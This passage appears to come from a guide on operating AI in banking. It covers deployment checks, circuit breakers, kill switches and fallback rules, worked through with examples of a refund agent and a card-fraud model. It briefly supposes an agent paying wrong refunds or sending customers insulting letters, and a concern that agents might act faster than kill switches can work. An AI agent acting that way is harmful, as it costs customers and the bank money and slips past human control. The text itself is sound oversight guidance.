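Software can enforce some of these conditions. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of such controls, including automatic checks that stop a new version from going live if it misses a safety threshold. They point out that a model can lose accuracy while the usual technical measures, such as memory use, look normal. They also found that the controls seldom connected a warning to a person who had to act on it. For each condition in the table, the bank should therefore name someone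 who will move the system back.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

If a system is losing money by the minute, moving it back after a monthly sample is too slow. Suppose an agent starts paying 20 wrong refunds of £50 each minute. If a person takes half an hour to notice, the bank loses £30,000. A circuit breaker that halts refunds when they reach £5,000 in an hour would stop the agent after five minutes. The bank still needs a kill switch, which a person uses to turn the system off, for problems that no preset limit covers, such as an agent sending customers insulting letters.

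Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium discussed whether AI agents might leave too little time for decisions for kill switches or circuit breakers to work as intended. They also warned that using a kill switch could halt payments. If several banks rely on the same supplier, their circuit breakers might trip within minutes of each other.

The bank therefore has to decide what happens after the system stops. Imagine a fraud model that checks 200,000 card payments an hour. One in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the average fraudulent payment is £80. If the bank switches the model off and lets every payment through, it will lose at most about £16,000 an hour. If it blocks every payment, customers won't be able to buy food or petrol. A few simple rules, such as holding only large payments to new merchants, would stop some of the fraud and let nearly everyone pay. For the refund agent, it is better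 to hold everything, because most customers can wait a day for a refund.

Switching off a system can also go wrong for technical reasons, as when Knight's staff spread the fault by removing the new code. A bank can reduce this risk by rehearsing, for example by turning off the fraud model for ten minutes early on a Sunday morning to check whether the simple rules take over and customers can still pay.
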